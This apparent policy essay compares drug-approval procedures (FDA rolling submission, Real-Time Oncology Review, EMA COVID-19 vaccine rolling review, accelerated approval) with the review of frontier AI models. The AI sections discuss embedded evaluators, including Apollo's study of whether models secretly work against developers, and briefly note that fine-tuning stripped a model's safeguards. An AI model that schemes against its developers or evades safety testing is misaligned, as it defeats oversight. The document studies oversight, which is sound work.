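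*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the agreements with four organisations that OpenAI announced on 16 November. Apollo Research will put six people inside the company for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

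Mowshowitz argues that this falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack, the company limits who they can talk to, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also called it a retreat. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support their criticism.

The arrangements differ in what evaluators can see and in who controls what they publish. The table includes *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed to this review before Anthropic offered closer access.

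| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, through an API, for ten business days | Anthropic could edit the text |
| Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but made no redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
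| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses.

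### What closeness does to independence

METR published the first results of its closer access to Anthropic on 5 November. Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR had spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data, so the work must have begun by late August, before Amodei's public commitment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. That is near the threshold Anthropic has set for itself, as it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one.

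METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had denied. METR disagreed publicly even though it had worked closely with the company.

The disagreement had little visible effect. Days later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again judged that it had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz considers that judgment indefensible given METR's findings. His case is strong, but it isn't conclusive because METR's estimate applied to a somewhat more capable internal model.

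METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't settle the dispute themselves. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but it means that the more evaluators see, the less of their conclusions outsiders can check. The FDA also keeps trade secrets confidential, but it publishes long reviews of the drugs it approves, and it can refuse approval.

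FDA reviewers may grow attached to a drug they helped to develop, but the company can't replace them. Embedded evaluators depend on the company for access, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may pass that test because it is so large, but Anthropic pays for its evaluation work and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

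Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But those examiners work for the regulator, which can order a bank to change its conduct. An AI regulator could similarly choose and pay the embedded evaluators itself.

Embedded evaluators have not yet sped up any release decision. METR's 11 weeks were longer than the roughly seven weeks a model typically leads Epoch AI's capabilities index, so evaluators would have to stay between releases and keep their knowledge up to date. A regulator could then let the embedded team advise the developer and have different people decide on the licence, but they would need time to learn the file, which would use up some of the time the early work saved.

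## Rolling submission in the United States

A company finishes some parts of a drug application long before others. Animal studies, for example, usually end well before the last trial. If the drug has fast track or breakthrough status, the company can ask to submit finished parts ahead of the rest, but it still has to produce all the evidence. The FDA often calls this rolling review in its documents, but the European Medicines Agency uses that name for a different procedure, in which it assesses data in cycles before the company formally applies.

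### The rules

Under the FDA's 2014 guidance on expedited programmes, a company usually proposes a rolling submission at the meeting it holds with the agency shortly before applying. A company with a breakthrough therapy can propose it earlier, for instance at the end-of-phase-2 meeting. The two sides discuss which data will support the drug's effectiveness, which parts of the application will come separately and when each will arrive.

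The FDA generally accepts only complete sections of an application, such as those on manufacturing, animal toxicology or clinical trials. Each section has to be good enough to go into a full application, so the company can't send drafts. If a final report later needs updating, the company files a formal amendment. The FDA occasionally accepts part of a section if reviewers can make real use of it. For example, it might accept a manufacturing section that still lacks long-term data on how well the drug keeps.

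The company must pay the application fee before reviewers can start on any part, but paying doesn't oblige them to start. *21 USC 356* provides only that the FDA "may commence review of portions" of an application. In practice, the FDA decides based on its staffing, its other work, how soon the rest of the application will arrive and whether starting early would be efficient.

The review clock starts only when the company tells the FDA that the application is complete. Suppose a company sends its toxicology section in January 2027, its manufacturing section in April and its clinical section on 15 September. If the drug is new and has priority review, its goal date falls in mid-May 2028, just as it would if the company had sent everything on 15 September. If the FDA doesn't read the first two sections before then, sending them early only means that the company pays its fee eight months sooner.

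Early submission alone may save no time. It helps if reviewers read the early sections and then either decide before the goal date or find a problem that the company can fix while it waits.

### An attempt to guarantee early reading

In the mid-2000s the FDA ran a pilot in which it promised to review parts of a drug application that were submitted early. Until then, by its own account, it had reviewed them "on a resource-available basis". According to the FDA's *General CMA Pilot 1 program criteria text box* (CMA stands for continuous marketing application), a company with a fast-track drug could submit up to about four parts as much as 12 months early, and the agency committed to review each part within six months.

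The FDA's *CMA Final Report Part III* describes modest results. The FDA approved seven of the ten drugs in the first round of review, but the evaluators thought only one of the ten had clearly benefited from the pilot. That drug's manufacturing section arrived four months before the rest, so the company had time to deal with the problems reviewers found. Another company sent its manufacturing section last, and problems in it pushed the goal date back by three months. The three drugs that the FDA did not approve had not been shown to work, and reviewing sections early couldn't have fixed that.

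The evaluators also looked at eight ordinary rolling applications. In three, reviewers had sent the company questions before the application was complete. In the other five, the evaluators couldn't tell whether reviewers had started early.

The guarantee required an estimated 190 to 360 extra hours of FDA staff time per application, mostly for additional meetings, letters and scheduling. Reviewers had worried about having to read sections twice, but this happened with only one drug. The agency did not expect to make the pilot permanent and gave logistics as the main reason, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Pilot 1 Fails to Fly*.

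Ten drugs are too few to support firm conclusions, and the evaluators had to judge what would have happened without the pilot. But the one clear success makes sense, because factory problems take months to fix and the fix doesn't depend on the last trial's results.

### Seeing the trial results first

A company typically needs several months after its main trial to assemble a full application. Rolling submission makes poor use of this time because the company can't submit the clinical section until it is complete. In February 2018 the FDA started Real-Time Oncology Review, a programme for cancer drugs, to let its reviewers work on the trial data during these months.

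The company applies once it has the headline results of its pivotal trial, the trial designed to supply the main evidence, and has locked the database so that nobody can change the data. The FDA's *Real-Time Oncology Review* gives a rough timetable, counted from the headline results:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Weeks 0–3 | The company applies, and the FDA decides in about 20 business days |
| Weeks 3–6 | The two sides agree on what to send and when |
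| Weeks 6–9 | The company starts sending data, in at most three batches before the final one |
| Weeks 10–16 | They meet, and the FDA may raise problems or ask for more analyses |
| Weeks 16–22 | The company completes the application and the review clock starts |

Reviewers can have the trial data for roughly two to four months before the review clock starts. They get the datasets and the statistical programs, so they can run their own analyses, but the full study report may come with the final batch. Goal dates stay the same. The FDA says it doesn't intend the programme to produce decisions before the goal date, though decisions have often come early.

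The breast cancer drug Kisqali was an early case. Its maker applied on 28 June 2018 to sell it for additional groups of patients, and the agency approved this less than a month later, according to the FDA's *Real-Time Review of Drug Applications is Now a Reality* (2018). Before the company applied, reviewers had begun analysing the data and had advised it on how to present them. The review therefore took longer than the time between application and approval, and Pink Sheet's *Off The Clock?* makes the same complaint about a "two-week review" under the programme. Patients still benefited, because the company would have spent those earlier months preparing its application anyway.

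### How much time it saved

The largest time savings are for new uses of drugs already on the market. *US Food and Drug Administration Review Time of Supplemental New Indication Approvals* (Dhodapkar, Ross and Ramachandran, 2023) covers every approval of a new use from 2017 to 2019. For entirely new drugs, the most useful comparison is *Maximizing Regulatory Review Efficiency* (Gao, Roberts and Guy, 2022), which covers cancer drugs approved in 2020. Both papers measure the time from complete application to approval.

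| Group | Approvals | Median review |
|---|---|---|
| New uses, real-time review | 12 | 3 months |
| New uses, other priority reviews | 49 | 6 months |
| New cancer drugs, real-time review | 5 | 5 months |
| New cancer drugs, other priority reviews | 9 | 6 months |
| New cancer drugs, other breakthrough therapies | 5 | 5.5 months |

The advantage for new drugs is small and depends on the measure. When measured by averages instead of medians, real-time reviews took 6.0 months, other priority reviews 6.03 and other breakthrough therapies 5.85. Gao and her co-authors worked for Roche and its subsidiary Genentech. The companies had put several drugs through the programme and had no obvious reason to play down its benefits.

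*Analysis of the Real-Time Oncology Review (RTOR) Pilot Program* (Feng, Virparia and Mui, 2021) examines the first four new drugs in the program. The FDA approved three of them between 2.8 and 4.1 months before their goal dates. The fourth, the myeloma drug Blenrep, damaged some patients' eyes, and the FDA approved it on its goal date after taking it to an advisory committee. Larger samples show a smaller gain for new drugs. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's RTOR Program Produces Approvals About One Month Sooner* reports a median review time of seven months, one month under the priority goal, and its *Real-Time Oncology Review Speeds Supplements At US FDA* reports a lead of only two weeks.

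These comparisons have a selection problem, because the FDA picks drugs for the programme after seeing their headline results. It wants drugs that look substantially better than existing treatments, with simple trials and easily interpreted results. Under the FDA's *Real-Time Oncology Review (RTOR)* (2023), applications should also have no features likely to lengthen the review, such as needing an advisory committee. Reviewers would probably have finished many of these applications quickly anyway. The three-month gap for new uses is especially suspect, since in those years the FDA also excluded applications with new toxicology data or changes to the drug's formulation.

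Getting trial data to reviewers earlier probably accounts for some of the three-month gain, but how much is unknown. For a new use of an approved drug, reviewers mostly examine trial data, so having the data early lets them do most of the work early. A new drug also needs a full review of its chemistry and factories, which the trial data don't help with.

A pilot outside cancer might have helped to answer this question. In October 2022 the FDA announced a similar pilot for new uses of drugs for other serious conditions, in which companies send most of the application about two months before the final study reports. Too few companies applied for the FDA to assess it. No company formally asked to join a version for new drugs.

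Critics have also questioned the evidence behind these approvals. Mooghali, Mohammad and colleagues (2024), in *Premarket Evidence and Postmarketing Requirements for Real-Time Oncology Review Indication Approvals*, found that 76 of the 363 cancer approvals from 2018 to 2023 went through the programme. Of the 61 that received full approval, 33 relied only on surrogate endpoints, measurements such as tumour shrinkage that stand in for what matters to patients. The study didn't compare them with cancer approvals outside the programme, so it doesn't show that early access to data lowered the standard. Still, the programme's preference for easily interpreted results may favour such endpoints, because tumour shrinkage shows up sooner than longer survival.

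### Which parts of an AI file could come early

An AI developer could also submit its file in parts. The parts about the company and its plans exist while the model is still training, but evaluators can't complete the parts about what the model does until the developer has fixed the final weights.

| Part of the file | Earliest useful review | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Security: who can copy the weights, and how the developer would notice a theft | During training | A move to another data centre, or wider staff access |
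| Test design: tasks, tools, number of attempts and thresholds | During training | An ability that nobody planned to test |
| Safeguards plan: what the developer will block, and how it will monitor accounts and respond to misuse | During training | A model more capable than the plan assumed |
| Results of capability tests | Final weights | Any further training |
| Results of attacks on the safeguards | Final weights, with the safeguards running | Any change to the weights or the safeguards |

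Security is the part of an application best suited to early review. A weakness in how a company guards its model's weights can take months to fix, as can a problem in a drug factory, and the fix doesn't depend on the model's test results. A regulator that found the weakness only after training would have to delay the release or accept the risk.

The safeguards plan is harder to settle early. Reviewers can judge whether it covers the right kinds of misuse, and testers can attack any filters that run separately from the model by using them with an older model. Neither group can learn how often the new model itself will refuse dangerous requests, because that depends on its weights.

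Moving a week of reading into the training period would shorten a 30-day review by almost a quarter, but the regulator would have to assign people to do the reading. An agency with few staff might do what the FDA often does and leave the early sections unread until the file is complete, especially if another developer's model is already under review.

AI developers could also save time after training ends by adapting Real-Time Oncology Review, in which the FDA sees trial data early, but only once the company has locked the database. The equivalent step for AI is fixing the model's weights. After that, the developer could send evaluators the raw results of each test as it finishes, before writing the system card. This would probably save only days, because a system card takes much less time to prepare than a drug application.

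### When a checkpoint's results expire

A completed section of a drug application usually doesn't need to be redone. Novo Nordisk's two-year cancer studies of semaglutide in mice and rats were as informative when the company applied for approval as when the studies ended, because the molecule hadn't changed. But a test report on an AI model checkpoint can go out of date during review if the developer continues training the model.

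The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, illustrate how early test results could become outdated during a rolling submission. An early version of the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. A regulator that had accepted the first result as a completed section would have had a success rate half as high as the later one.

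The difference could be partly luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores on ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. Evaluators would need about 40 attempts on each version to reliably distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. This uncertainty is also a reason to test again, because ten attempts on a checkpoint are weak evidence about that checkpoint and even weaker evidence about the model that follows it.

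Further training usually makes a model more capable, so alarming results from an early checkpoint are more likely to hold for the final model than reassuring ones. If stronger safeguards are required once a model can complete the attack at all, the early version had already crossed the threshold, and the developer could have started work on the safeguards immediately. If the early version had failed all ten times, the regulator would have learned much less, because a model with a 10% success rate has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and more training might raise that rate.

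Developers often train models to refuse dangerous requests towards the end of training, so a later checkpoint may score lower only because it refuses to answer. Evaluators would have to repeat the test on a version without refusal training before treating the model as safer.

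## The European rolling review of COVID-19 vaccines

The European Union authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine on 21 December 2020, only 21 days after the manufacturer applied. The German company BioNTech had developed the vaccine with Pfizer of the United States. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had been reviewing the data since early October under its rolling review procedure.

### The ordinary procedure

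A company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU normally sends the EMA all its data at once. *Accelerated Development of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes how two teams of experts from different national medicines agencies then write separate assessments. Other national agencies can comment on them. The EMA's human medicines committee combines the two reports and sends the company its open questions, which can take three rounds to settle.

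The committee has at most 210 days to give its opinion, not counting the time the company takes to answer its questions. If a company takes three months to answer the first round of questions and one month to answer the second, the opinion can come about 330 days after the application. For medicines of major public health interest, a company can ask for accelerated assessment, which cuts the 210 days to 150.

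### Assessment in cycles

In a European rolling review, the EMA's committee assesses each batch of data when it arrives, even while the trials are still running, whereas the FDA may leave early sections of an application unread.

The EMA began a rolling review only if a vaccine looked promising. A COVID-19 task force, with experts from across Europe, decided which vaccines qualified. According to the EMA, the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine qualified because laboratory studies and early trials in adults suggested that it triggered antibodies and T cells against the virus.

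In each cycle the company submitted a batch of data, and the assessors circulated a first report about two weeks later. The task force discussed the report and the committee adopted an interim opinion. The company could therefore hear about a problem early and work on it while the assessors read the next batch, rather than hearing about it only after they had reviewed the whole file, as under the ordinary procedure. The company applied formally once the committee thought it had enough data.

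### 21 days or 76

The EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021), named after the vaccine's brand, gives the dates of each step.

| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Length | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 6 October to 6 November | 4½ weeks | Laboratory and animal studies |
| Second cycle | 7 to 30 November | 3½ weeks | Manufacturing and quality |
| Formal application | 30 November to 21 December | 3 weeks | The whole file, including the main trial |

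The review took 76 days, 55 of them before the application. Between 20 November and 2 December, inspectors remotely assessed two American sites, one that made the active ingredient and one that tested the vaccine.

The main trial's analysis covered infections up to 14 November, so the committee had at most 37 days to review it. The result was easy to interpret because the vaccine's efficacy was 95%, with COVID-19 in 8 of 17,411 vaccinated participants and 162 of 17,511 who got a placebo. Reviewers would have needed longer to judge a vaccine with a modest effect.

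Questions about manufacturing took up much of the final week. The companies had made the trial doses with one process and the commercial doses with another, and the EMA needed assurance that the two produced equivalent vaccines. Its working party on biological medicines met on 15, 16 and 18 December, and company representatives answered questions by video at the second meeting. The committee had planned to decide by 29 December and did so eight days early.

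### The other vaccines

*Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* (Ghadanian and Schafheutle, 2023) lists when companies applied and when the EU authorised their vaccines. The table adds the dates on which the EMA announced or began each rolling review.

| Vaccine | Rolling review began | Application | Authorisation | Days from application | Days from start of review |
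|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 6 October 2020 | 30 November 2020 | 21 December 2020 | 21 | 76 |
| Moderna | 16 November 2020 | 30 November 2020 | 6 January 2021 | 37 | 51 |
| AstraZeneca | 1 October 2020 | 11 January 2021 | 29 January 2021 | 18 | 120 |
| Janssen | 1 December 2020 | 15 February 2021 | 11 March 2021 | 24 | 100 |
| Novavax | 3 February 2021 | 16 November 2021 | 20 December 2021 | 34 | 320 |

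AstraZeneca's vaccine was the quickest to be authorised when counted from the application but the second slowest when counted from the start of the review. Moderna's was among the slowest from the application and the quickest from the start of the review. The time from application to authorisation therefore depends heavily on how much the EMA had read beforehand. The European Parliamentary Research Service compared its own counts, which differ by a day in places from those used here, with the standard 210 days. Counted from the application, the Pfizer-BioNTech review was ten times as fast as an ordinary one, but it was less than three times as fast when counted from 6 October, the start of the rolling review.

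The longer figures also include time spent waiting. Novavax's review was open for over ten months, and for much of that time the assessors were probably waiting for the company's data. Rolling review can't speed up a company's trials or factory tests.

Some rolling reviews did not lead to authorisation. The EMA began reviewing a vaccine from the German company CureVac in February 2021, but it was only about 48% effective in its main trial, and CureVac withdrew it that October. The EMA began reviewing Russia's Sputnik V in March 2021, but the vaccine never received EU authorisation. These cases are some evidence that starting a review did not commit the EMA to approval. The procedure also means that assessors spend time on early data for products that later fail. Laboratory results could not have shown how low the efficacy of CureVac's vaccine would be.

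### What else made it fast

The virus's genetic sequence became public in January 2020, so the whole process took less than a year. The usual path from development to approval can take 10 to 20 years, according to Ghadanian and Schafheutle. Most of the time was saved before the review. Companies overlapped their trial phases, and governments helped to pay for development and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies could therefore start large-scale production early without bearing all the risk. The virus was also spreading so widely that trials could collect cases quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial began in late July and had counted 170 cases by mid-November.

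The review took 21 days from application instead of 210, a saving of 189 days. If the EMA had done the same 76 days of work but started on 30 November, it would have finished in mid-February, so starting early saved roughly 55 days. The other 134 or so came from working faster. The EMA put COVID-19 medicines ahead of other work. The saving was larger if an ordinary review would have stopped the clock while the company answered questions, since the published timetable shows no such pause.

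Rolling review itself changes the order of the steps, and it accounts for less than a third of the time saved. Much of the rest came from shortening the time vaccines spent in queues, partly by putting them ahead of other medicines.

Conditional marketing authorisation saved time because it lets the EU authorise a medicine on less complete data if having it immediately is worth the added risk and the company is likely to supply the rest. The Pfizer-BioNTech authorisation came with six obligations. Five, due by July 2021, required manufacturing data, such as a fuller description of the active ingredient and evidence that the factory process was consistent. The sixth, due in December 2023, was the final report of the main trial, with two years of follow-up. If the EMA had insisted on all the manufacturing data first, Europeans would have waited about seven more months.

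Conditional reviews took longer than standard ones between 1995 and 2016, according to research cited by Ghadanian and Schafheutle. Most companies had not planned to use the conditional route and fell back on it when their data looked too weak for a standard authorisation. In 2020, though, the route let companies apply earlier than they otherwise could have.

The main risk of applying early was that safety follow-up was short. In March 2021 doctors reported rare, serious blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, at first mainly in women under 60. The EMA had two weeks to produce a recommendation, according to *EMA's Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wathion, 2023), a personal account by its former deputy executive director. The agency concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks for adults of all ages and added warnings to the product information. An ordinary 210-day review would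 probably not have found the clots, because they were too rare to show up reliably in a trial of tens of thousands of people. Doctors found them because millions were being vaccinated and regulators were collecting reports of side effects.

### Three regulators and one vaccine

Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020 and the United States on 11 December, 10 days before the EU. Wathion says the EU decided later because its authorisation covered all batches, so the committee needed more assurance that the factories would keep making the same vaccine. The British authorisation was temporary and applied to a limited number of batches, while the FDA's emergency authorisation initially relied on the agency checking test results for each batch before distribution.

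The dates only partly support Wathion, who was defending his former agency. Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November and BioNTech applied to the EMA on 30 November. Each agency then took 21 days, so the whole gap with the United States came from the later application. Moderna's vaccine allows a fairer comparison, because the company applied to both agencies on 30 November. The FDA took 18 days and the EMA took 37, which fits Wathion's explanation better.

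EU countries could have issued their own temporary authorisations, as Britain did, but preferred to wait for the EMA. *Regulatory policy and pharmaceutical innovation in the United Kingdom after Brexit* puts the resulting delay at 19 days for Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine and 30 days for AstraZeneca's. During a severe winter wave, these delays probably led to more deaths, though how many depends on how many doses the companies could have delivered in those weeks.

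The wait had a small benefit. By the time the EMA decided, vaccination campaigns already under way had produced three reports of severe allergic reactions, a risk not seen in the trials. The EMA advised giving the vaccine only where staff could resuscitate a patient, and not giving a second dose to anyone who had a severe allergic reaction to the first.

Pfizer and BioNTech applied to the FDA for a full licence for the same vaccine on 18 May 2021, and the agency approved it 97 days later, on 23 August. Even with priority review, this took more than four times as long as the emergency decision.

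### What it cost and whether it will last

The EMA was short-staffed when the pandemic began. It had just moved from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and had lost employees and the expertise of the British regulator. To free assessors for COVID-19 medicines, the EMA and the national agencies postponed some other work, though Wathion says they postponed as little as possible.

Companies would like rolling review for many more medicines. Wathion warns that the European network is "not at all equipped" for this without substantially more staff and money. The review of the first vaccine makes his warning believable, even though agencies often ask for more money. The two national teams delivered their reports on the same day, five days before the decision, and at least four expert groups met that week.

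A reform of EU medicines law will make a version of the procedure permanent. Under the new rules, the EMA may offer a "phased review" of a medicine of major public health interest that addresses an unmet medical need, of certain antibiotics and other antimicrobials, or of a product for a public health emergency. The EMA can suspend or cancel the review if the data are too immature. Companies must submit complete data packages for individual parts of the file. This is closer to the FDA's practice of accepting finished sections than to the 2020 reviews, in which companies submitted data as they became available.

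The Council of the European Union formally adopted the reform on 28 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Era For EU Pharma*. The European Parliament has since given it final approval, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*. The reform still has to be signed and published, and the EMA expects the new rules to apply from 2028, according to its *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. The agency may already be trying out the approach, since it began a phased assessment of daraxonrasib, a drug for advanced pancreatic cancer, in July 2026, according to *EMA Launches Phased Reviews; Why GMP Submission Strategies Must Change* (2026), an article by the consultancy Zamann Pharma.

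The reform also cuts the committee's ordinary deadline from 210 days to 180, as Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* explains. Assessors will therefore have less time for each ordinary application while also taking on phased reviews. The reform turns three specialist committees into working groups, which should free some time, but nobody knows yet whether it will be enough.

### Vaccines adapted to new variants

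By 2022 the virus had changed so much that the original vaccines protected less well, and companies began to adapt them. According to Walder Wyss' *Covid-19 vaccines* (2022), the EMA opened a rolling review of an adapted Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in June. Nobody had yet decided which variants the vaccine would target. According to the EMA's *Start of rolling review for adapted Comirnaty COVID-19 vaccine*, its committee began with manufacturing data and expected data on the immune response later.

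On 1 September the EMA recommended adapted versions of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. Both targeted the original virus and BA.1, an early form of the Omicron variant. The EMA treated them as changes to the existing authorisations, so the companies did not need new ones.

The review of the adapted vaccines took about eleven weeks, roughly as long as the original review. The companies saved time in gathering the evidence. The first Pfizer-BioNTech trial planned for 44,000 participants and counted who fell ill. For the adapted vaccines, the companies ran much smaller trials and measured antibodies as a surrogate endpoint. They also had to show that they could make the new version to the same quality.

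This was reasonable because the companies had changed only the active ingredient, messenger RNA, which carries genetic instructions that the body's cells use to make the virus's spike protein. The adapted vaccine carried instructions for a second version of that protein. The fatty particles around the RNA and the total dose stayed the same, so the original vaccine's safety record still applied to most of the product.

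Later in September, the EMA recommended a booster for the BA.4 and BA.5 forms of Omicron, relying largely on human data from the BA.1 version. Antibody results can show that a vaccine provokes a stronger response to a new variant, but they are weaker evidence of how many infections it will prevent. The EMA therefore accepted more uncertainty about the size of the benefit. A mistake would have meant a weaker booster than people had hoped for.

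### Assessing an AI model in cycles

An AI regulator could run a rolling review during a model's final months of training. The developer would submit its security arrangements first, then results from a checkpoint, then the final weights. Evaluators would send questions at the end of each review cycle, so that the developer could fix weaknesses in the safeguards while training continued. The regulator would accept a formal application only when it had enough evidence to decide.

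Early review cycles would be less conclusive than they were for vaccines, because a checkpoint's test results can go out of date. The regulator could carry forward working test equipment, agreed methods and a list of the dangerous abilities closest to a threshold. It would still need enough time at the end for the decisive tests. The EMA kept three weeks for the formal application, even though it had already worked on the file for eight weeks.

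The EMA's use of two assessment teams would also be worth copying. A second team that works separately and writes its own report would give some protection if the first became too sympathetic to the developer, but it would require more staff.

Staffing would be the hardest part of using rolling review for AI models. If a regulator had spent 76 days on each of Anthropic's four releases between June and September 2026, it would have had at least two of these reviews open for most of the summer, and three at once in mid-July, even without reviewing any other developer's models. The EMA managed its workload in 2020 by taking assessors off other medicines. A regulator that only reviews AI models would have no other work to postpone, so it would have to open rolling reviews only for the models most likely to pose new dangers.

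### Reviewing an upgraded model by what has changed

The adapted vaccines are a precedent for testing mainly the changes when a developer upgrades an AI model the regulator has already examined. This approach is safe only if a small change has a small effect, and the EMA's treatment of the first vaccine shows what kind of evidence can support that assumption.

The commercial doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine contained somewhat more broken RNA than the trial doses because the manufacturing process had changed. The EMA accepted them partly because earlier tests had found similar immune responses at doses from 10 to 30 micrograms, so a 30-microgram dose with somewhat less intact RNA should still work. The trial doses had also contained RNA fragments and had an acceptable safety record, and the amounts of fragments were tiny. The EMA had therefore measured the change and had evidence about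 how much it mattered and how much room for error there was. It still required the companies to supply more data afterwards.

Evaluators of AI models often lack evidence about how much a given kind of change matters, especially when the change is further training. In 2023, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere largely removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples. This took little effort but greatly changed what the model would do for a malicious user.

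Changes outside the weights are easier to trust. If a developer replaces a separate filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the model's abilities stay the same, so evaluators can attack the new filter without repeating the capability tests. Adding a tool also leaves the weights unchanged, but a model that can now run code or search the internet may be able to do much more.

When a developer trains a reviewed model further, the regulator would have to rely on repeated tests and on how far the model scores below a threshold. Suppose the regulator requires stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of the tasks in a hacking test. If the last fully reviewed version completed 20%, and similar updates by the developer had raised the score by at most 5 percentage points, the next update would need only a short retest and a check that the model still refuses dangerous requests.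 If the last version had completed 45%, an ordinary update could take it to the threshold, and the evaluators would need to run the full tests.

Small updates can also add up. Five updates of 5 points each would take the model from 20% to 45%, though each would look minor compared with the previous version. The regulator should therefore compare every update with the last version it reviewed in full, as the vaccine companies compared the immune response to their adapted vaccines with the response to the original. It should also order a new full review after a set period or a set amount of further training, because the shorter tests cover only the dangers that evaluators already know to look for.

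## Accelerated approval on provisional evidence

The EU authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine while the makers still had to give regulators six sets of data. Since 1992 the FDA has also been able to approve a drug first and get the rest of the evidence later, through accelerated approval. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or feel better, on condition that the company then finds out. The FDA's other expedited programmes help companies reach the usual proof sooner, whereas accelerated approval changes what they have to prove before the first sale. Woodcock and Marks call it the only expedited programme that provides a different route to approval. The FDA used it for 44 of the 367 novel drugs it approved from 2011 to 2018.

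### The 1992 rule

People with HIV drove the change because they were willing to accept some uncertainty about a drug to get it earlier, according to BIO (2022), the American biotechnology trade association.

*Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers drugs that offer a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. The company must show in adequate and well-controlled trials that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company can instead rely on an early clinical result, such as fewer relapses of multiple sclerosis in the first 13 months of treatment.

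The company must then run confirmatory trials with "due diligence" to test whether patients really benefit. The FDA can withdraw the approval after a hearing if a trial doesn't confirm the benefit or the company delays the trials.

The rule also covers drugs that work but are too dangerous for ordinary use. The FDA can restrict such a drug to certain hospitals or specially trained doctors, or allow it only alongside specified medical procedures. The company has already shown that the drug is effective, so the restrictions are there to reduce risk, not to make up for missing evidence of benefit.

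### How good a surrogate has to be

The FDA grades surrogates by how much evidence connects them to the outcome. Many different drugs that lower blood pressure have also reduced strokes, so that link is firm. Tumour shrinkage in some cancers is reasonably likely to predict longer survival, but the link is less certain. Other measurements look relevant but predict little. The FDA notes in its 2014 guidance that drugs raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have not protected the heart as expected. A measurement can also be informative for one drug but not another. If an antibiotic brings down a patient's fever, it may be curing the infection, but ibuprofen can bring down the same fever without affecting the infection.

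The FDA's usual standard of "substantial evidence" still applies, but a company can meet it by showing convincingly that its drug shrinks tumours, for example, without establishing whether patients live longer.

The trials are also small. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, studied 167 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA gave accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. Among the 133 that the FDA had since confirmed or withdrawn, the median main trial had 130 patients, and about two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group. Trials of that size easily miss uncommon side effects.

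### HIV drugs

For HIV drugs, the surrogate was viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. A company could get accelerated approval by showing that its drug suppressed the virus for 24 weeks, and then had to show that the suppression lasted about a year. Prolonged suppression was found to reduce illness and death. After years of experience with these drugs, the FDA accepted the 24-week measurement for full approval in some circumstances.

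Infectious diseases made up 65% of accelerated approvals in the programme's first ten years, according to Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. The FDA confirmed 44 of the 52 approvals from that period, taking a median of 3.9 years.

Some later drugs were confirmed much faster. The FDA confirmed its approval of the lung cancer drug osimertinib in March 2017, about 16 months after approving it on provisional evidence. The confirmatory trial was already running when the drug was first approved.

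### Makena's twelve years on sale

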